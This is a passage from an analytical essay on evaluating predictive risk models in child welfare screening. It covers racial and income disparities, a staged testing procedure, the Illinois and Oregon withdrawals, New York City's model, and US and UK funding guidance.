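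- Investigators then placed Black children in foster care 1.7 points more often, a large difference given that they placed only 3.4 percent of the children they investigated.
- Over both steps, calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care. Screening accounted for at most 19 percent of this difference, so a perfectly fair screening tool would have left most of it in place.
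- The difference in placement was concentrated among children who would be maltreated again, of whom 8 percent of the Black children and 4 percent of the white children entered foster care. Among the others, it was small and could have been due to chance.

A comparison without this adjustment can give a different impression. *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare* (Baron, Goldstein and Ryan, 2023) found that in most foster care systems, Black children are overrepresented mainly because agencies investigate them more often. Once an investigation had begun, investigators removed Black and white children at similar rates. Similar removal rates can still mean unequal treatment if the two groups face different risks at home.

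The Michigan study measures future maltreatment by whether the agency investigates the child again within six months. Biased reporting affects this proxy too. If people report Black children too readily, some safe Black children will count as endangered, and the true disparity will be larger than the estimate.

Errors in recording race can also hide disparities. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) compared the race that investigators recorded with self-reported race. Investigators misclassified 8 to 9 percent of Black and white children. Baron and colleagues estimate that these errors hid about 24 percent of the unwarranted disparity in placements.

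Rittenhouse and colleagues applied the method in Allegheny, using foster care within six months as the sign of maltreatment. Allegheny doesn't seem to assign calls to screeners at random, so they could only calculate a range for the unwarranted disparity in screening. It was between 8.8 and 10.4 before the tool and between 6.2 and 7.2 afterwards. They give the first range in percentage points in one passage and in percent in another, but points fit better with the raw gap of 10.9 points. On this measure, the tool reduced the unwarranted disparity, but most of it remained.

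### Poor families

There is less evidence on income, and it is less favorable. Haim and Vaithianathan report that a 2022 study by Parker and colleagues compared counties within one state and found that models led to more investigation of poorer families in some counties and to smaller disparities in others.

Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, matched more than a million investigations from before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted such tools. Agencies in these counties used the tools during investigations, not at screening. The most common tool predicted the chance that an investigator would confirm maltreatment again within 12 months. If it was above 50 percent, the caseworker reviewed the evidence in depth and a supervisor checked the file.

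After the risk model was adopted, investigators confirmed maltreatment about 1 percent less often overall. The decline was concentrated among Black, Hispanic and lower-risk children, with no significant change for white children. Confirmations rose among high-risk children, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance. A county that checked only for racial gaps would have missed this increase among poor families.

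The increase may mean that investigators found more real maltreatment, or that a high score made them more willing to confirm an allegation. It is impossible to tell which from the data, because the people who saw the scores also made the findings. Eiermann found no reduction in later confirmations, so there was no sign that the extra attention prevented further maltreatment. Findings about poverty in these federal data also need caution, and Baron and colleagues avoided the public assistance variable in their national study because other researchers had questioned its quality.

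### Why a smaller gap may not help children

Suppose two groups each include 100 children in serious danger, and an agency protects 80 in one group and 40 in the other. It can close the gap by protecting 40 more children in the second group or 40 fewer in the first.

The national pattern may be closer to the second case. In their national study, Baron and colleagues found that the unwarranted disparity in foster care placements shrank between 2008 and 2020, mainly because agencies placed fewer Black children who were likely to be maltreated again if left at home. They warn that this may have put some of those children at greater risk. They calculate that in Michigan, lowering the placement rate of investigated Black children to that of white children would widen the racial gap in adult convictions by 10 percent.

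Their warning holds only if foster care is better for these children than staying at home. The Michigan studies support this for children on the margin of removal, but Doyle's results from Illinois suggest the opposite. If foster care does more harm than good, agencies could close the same gap and benefit Black children by removing fewer of them.

The same uncertainty applies to investigations in Allegheny. In the simplest version of Rittenhouse and colleagues' analysis, the share of Black referrals that were investigated fell by 4.0 percentage points after the launch, while the share of white referrals fell by 0.7. The gap therefore narrowed mainly because the county investigated fewer Black families. Those families benefited if their children were safe, but any children who were unsafe may have lost protection.

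An evaluation should therefore report what happened to each group and the difference between them. Researchers have already linked Allegheny's referrals to hospital records, so the county could check whether injuries among Black children whose referrals it closed became more or less common after the launch. If injuries became less common and investigations also fell, the county would have good evidence that it had spared families needless investigations without leaving more children in danger.

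## Deciding whether to adopt, change or withdraw a model

An agency should start with the tests that take the least time and affect the fewest families, and stop as soon as the model fails one. A check on old records takes some of the analysts' time and affects no families, while a trial can last more than a year and changes which families the agency investigates. The UK Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) recommends roughly this order to English councils.

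### The decision and the pass marks

The agency should first write down which decision the score might change and how staff make that decision now. The description should be specific enough to test, such as "choosing which 2,200 of the county's 10,000 referrals to investigate" rather than "improving child safety". The Department for Education also tells councils to ask what staff would do differently, whether staff have the capacity to do it, and which solutions that don't rely on data the council has considered. If investigators already have too many cases, hiring more investigators may help more than giving them a better list of families.

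The agency should then choose its outcomes and pass marks before anyone sees a result, as What Works did in England with its mark of 0.65. A fixed mark for precision is much harder to meet when the event is rare, so the agency would do better to set its marks relative to current practice. For example, it could require the model to find at least 25 more removals a year than screeners do with the same number of investigations. Parents and their lawyers should help to set the marks, because needless investigations harm parents.

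### Past data and a silent run

Suppose the hypothetical county's screeners investigated 2,200 referrals last year and found 250 of the 500 removals. The model's 2,200 highest-scoring referrals include 300. Both methods found the same 200, so the model found 100 that screeners missed, and screeners found 50 that the model missed. The gain is 50 removals, and its uncertainty depends on the cases where the two methods disagree:

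standard error of the gain ≈ √(100 + 50) ≈ 12

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 74, so the model just passes. The comparison favors the screeners, because their choices help to produce the removals counted in their favor. The county should therefore repeat the comparison using injuries recorded by hospitals. It should also test a simple count of each family's earlier referrals.

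If the model passes, the county can run it silently, scoring each new referral without showing anyone the result. The Department for Education recommends testing on live data because a model trained on old cases takes no account of recent changes in policy. A silent run also catches technical faults, such as the one that made Allegheny's tool display wrong scores for more than a year. If 2 percent of scores are wrong, an analyst who recalculates 150 randomly chosen scores has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error:

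1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The county expects to flag 22 percent of referrals, or 550 of the 2,500 that arrive in three months. If the silent run flags 700, chance can't explain the difference, and the families or the records have probably changed since the developers built the model. Removals within two years take too long to check at this stage, but the county can check removals within three months. It should keep these results, because once staff know the scores, that knowledge can influence later results.

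### The trial and afterwards

The next step is to show staff the scores for a random half of households and compare children's injuries between the two halves. A single county may have too few children for a clear answer, so it should decide beforehand how to treat an unclear one. It could stop if the confidence interval for injuries includes a rise of more than 5 percent. The tool in the Colorado trial would have passed, because the interval ended at a rise of 2 percent. With half as many children and the same estimate, the interval would have reached a rise of about 11 percent, and the tool would have failed. A county in that position could continue the trial jointly with its neighbors.

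After a full launch, help for flagged families can prevent the predicted harm and make correct flags look like false alarms. The county can avoid this by continuing to hide the score for a random tenth of households. It should also set a date when its permission to use the model expires unless new evidence supports renewal.

| Question | Measure | Data needed | Result that should stop the project |
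|---|---|---|---|
| Could a score change the decision? | Share of referrals on which the law leaves staff a choice; capacity to act | Screening rules and caseloads | Staff could not act differently |
| Does the predicted event stand for harm? | Injuries at high and low scores, with a placebo such as cancer | Past referrals linked to hospital records | Injuries rise with the score no more than the placebo does |
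| Does the model beat current practice? | Removals and injuries found with equal numbers of investigations; net benefit by household | Recent referrals that developers did not use for training | No clear gain over screeners or over a count of earlier referrals |
| Does it work on new referrals? | Wrong scores, flags per week, early calibration | Several months of hidden scores | Faults that developers can't fix, or more flags than staff can handle |
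| Do staff choose better with it? | Later harm to children whom staff screen out; quality of overrides | Decisions and reasons from a randomized trial | More harm among screened-out children than without the score |
| Are children safer? | Hospital visits for injuries | Hospital records for both halves of the trial | The confidence interval includes a rise above the agreed limit |
| Does any group lose? | Injuries and needless investigations in each group | Race, income and location | More of either in one group, with no benefit to that group |
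| Does it still work? | The same measures every year | Households whose scores stay hidden | The model misses a pass mark even after recalibration |

### Illinois

Agencies seem to have rarely followed a procedure like this. *Beware the algorithm* (Burke, Knowles and Ashworth, 2026), a review of 37 studies, starts from the premise that children's services often adopt predictive analytics without adequate scrutiny of its assumptions, accuracy or social consequences. Two American cases show how agencies have decided to withdraw a model.

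In December 2017, the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services said it would end Rapid Safety Feedback, a $366,000 program that scored children from 1 to 100 after an allegation of abuse. The Florida nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology, also in Florida, produced the scores. The program had been central to reforms that an earlier director promised after a series of child deaths, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*. The new director, Beverly Walker, said the program "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017).

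One complaint was about the probabilities. The Tribune found that the program had given 4,100 children a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury and 369 children a 100 percent chance, according to Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software*. If the 90 percent figure had been right, about 3,700 of those 4,100 children would have died or been seriously injured. Eckerd Connects' *Response to Chicago Tribune story* explains that the scores measured how closely a child's case resembled past cases, not the chance of harm, and concedes that the wording on the state's screens was confusing. A caseworker who took "90 percent" literally would have been badly misled, even if the program ranked children well.

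The other complaint was that the program had missed children who died. Gizmodo names two, both under two years old. Two misses are weak evidence against the model, because one that caught 60 percent of such cases would still miss both about one time in six (0.4² = 0.16). Ten misses out of ten would be very strong evidence, since the same model would miss all ten only about once in 10,000 times. Walker said that the program was not predicting "any of the bad cases", but how much that shows depends on how many there were. An evaluator would need to count every death and serious injury in the period, along with every high score, and check how many of those children staff had already recognized as being in danger.

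Eckerd Connects defended the model and blamed the data, saying the state had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied. Illinois also seems to have doubted its records. The Associated Press reported that the department wanted to change how it linked investigations and was considering asking for a law that would let it keep records of unproven allegations. If the records caused the failure, a better model using the same records would also have failed.

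Walker's decision was still reasonable, since the department did not trust the scores and apparently had no evidence that they helped children. But the public reasons for it were a few terrible cases and some implausible percentages, rather than a measured comparison with how staff performed without the model. A silent run could have revealed the implausible percentages and many of the data errors before any caseworker relied on the scores.

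### Oregon

Oregon's hotline workers used an algorithm, part of the state's Safety at Screening Tool, that gave each report a risk score. On May 19, 2022, the Department of Human Services emailed staff that they would stop using the algorithm by the end of June (Willamette Week, *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk*, 2022). The department said it made the decision after "extensive analysis" and wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2022).

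A difference between groups is a legitimate reason to withdraw a model, and Oregon at least named the kind of measure it was concerned about. But the state doesn't seem to have published the analysis, so outsiders can't tell how large the disparity was or whether the algorithm had increased it. The announcement came weeks after an Associated Press story on Allegheny's tool, which had inspired Oregon's. That story drew on the Carnegie Mellon research that found a large racial gap if the tool acted alone. The gap was much smaller when screeners worked with the tool, and the figures came from a different state.

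Oregon replaced its algorithm with Structured Decision Making, a family of checklists that many other states use. Officials expected the new process to lead to better and more racially equitable decisions (Ho and Burke, 2022, *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*). A spokesman said the algorithm could not work with the new process (Tech Newsday, 2022, *Oregon Scraps AI Tool Used In Child Welfare System*), so Oregon may have withdrawn it partly because the state was changing its whole screening system.

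A checklist can produce disparities too, because screeners fill it in and some of its questions may concern a family's history with the agency. Oregon could have tested the officials' expectation by applying both tools to the same old referrals, setting them to select the same number of families, and comparing the racial gaps and the injuries each tool missed. Without that comparison, the public can't know whether the state faced a difficult choice, such as a checklist that halved the racial gap but missed twice as many injured children.

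### New York City

New York City has kept its model, which it first used in May 2018, according to the city's *LL35* (2025), an official list of the algorithms that city agencies use. Ten days into an investigation, the model estimates each child's chance of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The investigation gets the score of its highest-scoring child. A quality assurance unit then reviews the investigations with the highest scores, about 3,000 of the roughly 50,000 that the city's child welfare agency opens each year, according to *LL35* (2024).

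The most informative public evidence about testing is still the internal audit that The Markup obtained. In that audit, the model outperformed earlier criteria such as whether a child was under one or a caretaker had abused drugs or alcohol. This is the right kind of comparison for the third question in the table, and neither Illinois nor Oregon seems to have published one. The audit also found probable bias in the data. An agency spokeswoman told The Markup that "no predictive tool is entirely free from bias" and that the agency audits the model's performance and mixes recent with older data to limit the influence of historical patterns.

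The public evidence does not show whether the extra reviews protect children. Later substantiations would be a poor measure of this, because the reviews may lead investigators to confirm more allegations.

New York could learn more about the effect of its reviews without hiding any scores. Its unit has room for only 3,000 reviews, so families just above the cut-off get a review while very similar families just below it do not. The city already has seven years of these decisions to study. If it compared 500 children on each side of the cut-off for each year, and 10 percent of those without a review later went to hospital with an injury, it would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 8 percent among those reviewed. The real calculation would be more complicated because the city selects cases throughout the year.

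The EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the model uses 279 variables, including neighborhood and the mother's age, and that it can put families under closer scrutiny without proper justification or oversight. Parents don't normally know that the city has scored them, so they can't point out errors in their records. An evaluation could partly make up for this by inviting a sample of parents to check the facts behind their scores.

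### What American funders ask for

ACF's brief in favor of predictive models says that randomized trials and other comparative studies suggest the models could improve child safety, save time and reduce disparities. It sets no requirements, so it doesn't oblige agencies to produce such evidence themselves. An ACF press release mistakenly dates the brief to March 2025. The brief is dated March 5, 2026, and draws on a meeting held in December 2025.

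The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) sets requirements for new grants from its Children's Bureau. Each agency must explain how it will monitor and recalibrate its model and check that its risk thresholds suit the area. It must also name the outcomes it expects and say how it will measure them. But those outcomes need not include injuries or any other direct measure of harm to children, and the notice does not require a comparison group. An agency could meet the requirements by reporting a well-calibrated model and satisfied staff.

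The scoring of applications reflects these priorities. Evaluation is worth 10 of the 120 points, the same as the bonus for joining, or planning to join, a federal campaign called A Home for Every Child. Organizational capacity is worth 40. Preparation for testing and evaluation also counts toward the 25 points for an applicant's general approach, so evaluation counts for somewhat more than 10 points.

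In August 2026, ACF chose eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation from 21 applicants, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Each will receive roughly $600,000 over three years. Allegheny's two outside evaluations alone cost about $405,000, or about two-thirds of a grant. If an agency starts using a model one year into its project, the first families will complete a two-year follow-up just as the grant ends.

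StateScoop reports that ACF plans to track the projects alongside data from A Home for Every Child, which aims for at least one foster home for each child in care. The ratio of foster homes to children in care is a poor test of a risk model, because a state could improve it by removing fewer children, whether or not those children were safe at home.

Some of the grantees will use models to sort hotline calls, and together they could run the large trial that a single county can't. The grant already requires monthly meetings, where they could agree on a shared design. They could also draw on James Bell Associates' *Conducting Randomized Controlled Trials in Child Welfare Practice Settings*, a brief written partly for Children's Bureau grantees, which calls randomized trials essential and says agencies can run them successfully with careful planning.

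Checking for unequal effects may be harder. The notice forbids grantees, as far as the law permits, to spend the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion. But it also awards points for experience with "ethical and equity considerations". A grantee can't easily tell whether it may use the money to compare injuries among Black and white children, so it should ask ACF in writing or pay for that analysis from another source.

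### What the UK government asks for

The Department for Education is more cautious about predicting what will happen to individual children. It advises councils to try this only if they have strong data, experienced data scientists and outside oversight, and notes that recent evaluations had not shown machine learning to be effective at it. It also tells them to avoid tools that refer high-scoring children for assessment without a professional considering the evidence. Allegheny's high-risk protocol would probably be acceptable under this advice because supervisors can overrule it, but a version that was much harder to overrule might not be.

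Its advice on outcomes goes further than the American grant notice's. Councils should collect data on how children are doing before they introduce a tool, set benchmarks for precision and recall, and check accuracy for different groups. Testing should then show clearly that children and families will probably do better with the tool, and that it will probably work better than existing methods or do something new. If it doesn't, the council may have to redesign or abandon the tool.

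Even so, a council could follow this advice without measuring harm to children after launch. The guidance lists time saved and changes in staff attitudes among the possible signs of success, and the limited live trial it describes would assess the quality of decisions. The guidance is also non-statutory, so councils have no legal duty to follow it.

In *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026), the Department for Education acknowledged having "limited information" about councils' use of such technology. Its consultation, which closed on May 1, 2026, asked councils where they used it, what effects it had and what hindered its use. Bath's *Predictive AI in children's social care*, which assesses the government's approach, argues for a pause before going further. A short pause would do little harm where councils have not yet started. Where models are already in use,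 the government would learn more by requiring councils to publish their test results before any pause, because switching the models off would end the chance to compare decisions with and without them.

### The objection to prediction itself

Some critics think that good results on these measures would not be enough to justify adopting a model. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base decisions about that person on the prediction. They discuss eight examples, including Allegheny's tool, and argue that such systems share problems that better engineering can't remove. In their view, a prediction doesn't show which action would help, the recorded outcome differs from what the agency cares about, people's lives are hard to predict, and the people affected have little ability to contest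 the decisions. They therefore want developers to show why a system is legitimate before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to prove that it does harm.

Families raise related objections. British parents in the study *Pre-problem families* worried about accuracy, fairness, stereotyping and the idea that a family's past determines its future. Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing* describes a Black mother who grew up in the child protection system and survived abuse. Her son later spent five years in foster care, where he was also abused. Including a mother's time in care may improve a model's AUC, but she may feel that the state is counting its own failure to protect her as a child against her as a parent.

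Defenders of these models reply that unaided screening must pass the same test. An agency that stops using a model still has to decide whether to send an investigator, so its screeners have to guess what will happen to a family, often from the same records. They too may hold a mother's childhood against her. A screener's hunch is hard to contest, and few agencies have checked whether those hunches protect children.

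This reply is strong for hotline calls, where somebody has reported a concern and the agency must respond in some way. It is much weaker for scoring families nobody has reported, because the agency doesn't have to make those predictions. It could instead offer home visits to every new parent in a poor neighborhood, for example, or let parents ask for help themselves. Comparing the model only with unaided staff would leave out these alternatives.

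The reply also leaves out that a parent can dispute a screener's reason more easily than a score. If a screener sends an investigator because a caller described a burn, the parent can respond to that claim, but a score of 19 built from hundreds of inputs gives the parent much less to dispute. An agency can reduce this problem by requiring staff to base every investigation on something in the current allegation and to use the score only to decide which of those cases need attention first. It could then run the trial with that rule in place to find out whether the rule leaves children less protected, and by how much.

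An agency can measure what it would give up by leaving out an input such as a mother's time in foster care as a child, as with the juvenile probation records in Allegheny's model. It can't determine by measurement whether using that input is fair. If the model without it identifies 240 removals instead of 300 among the same number of flagged families, the agency has a moral choice to make, and the affected parents should have a say in it.
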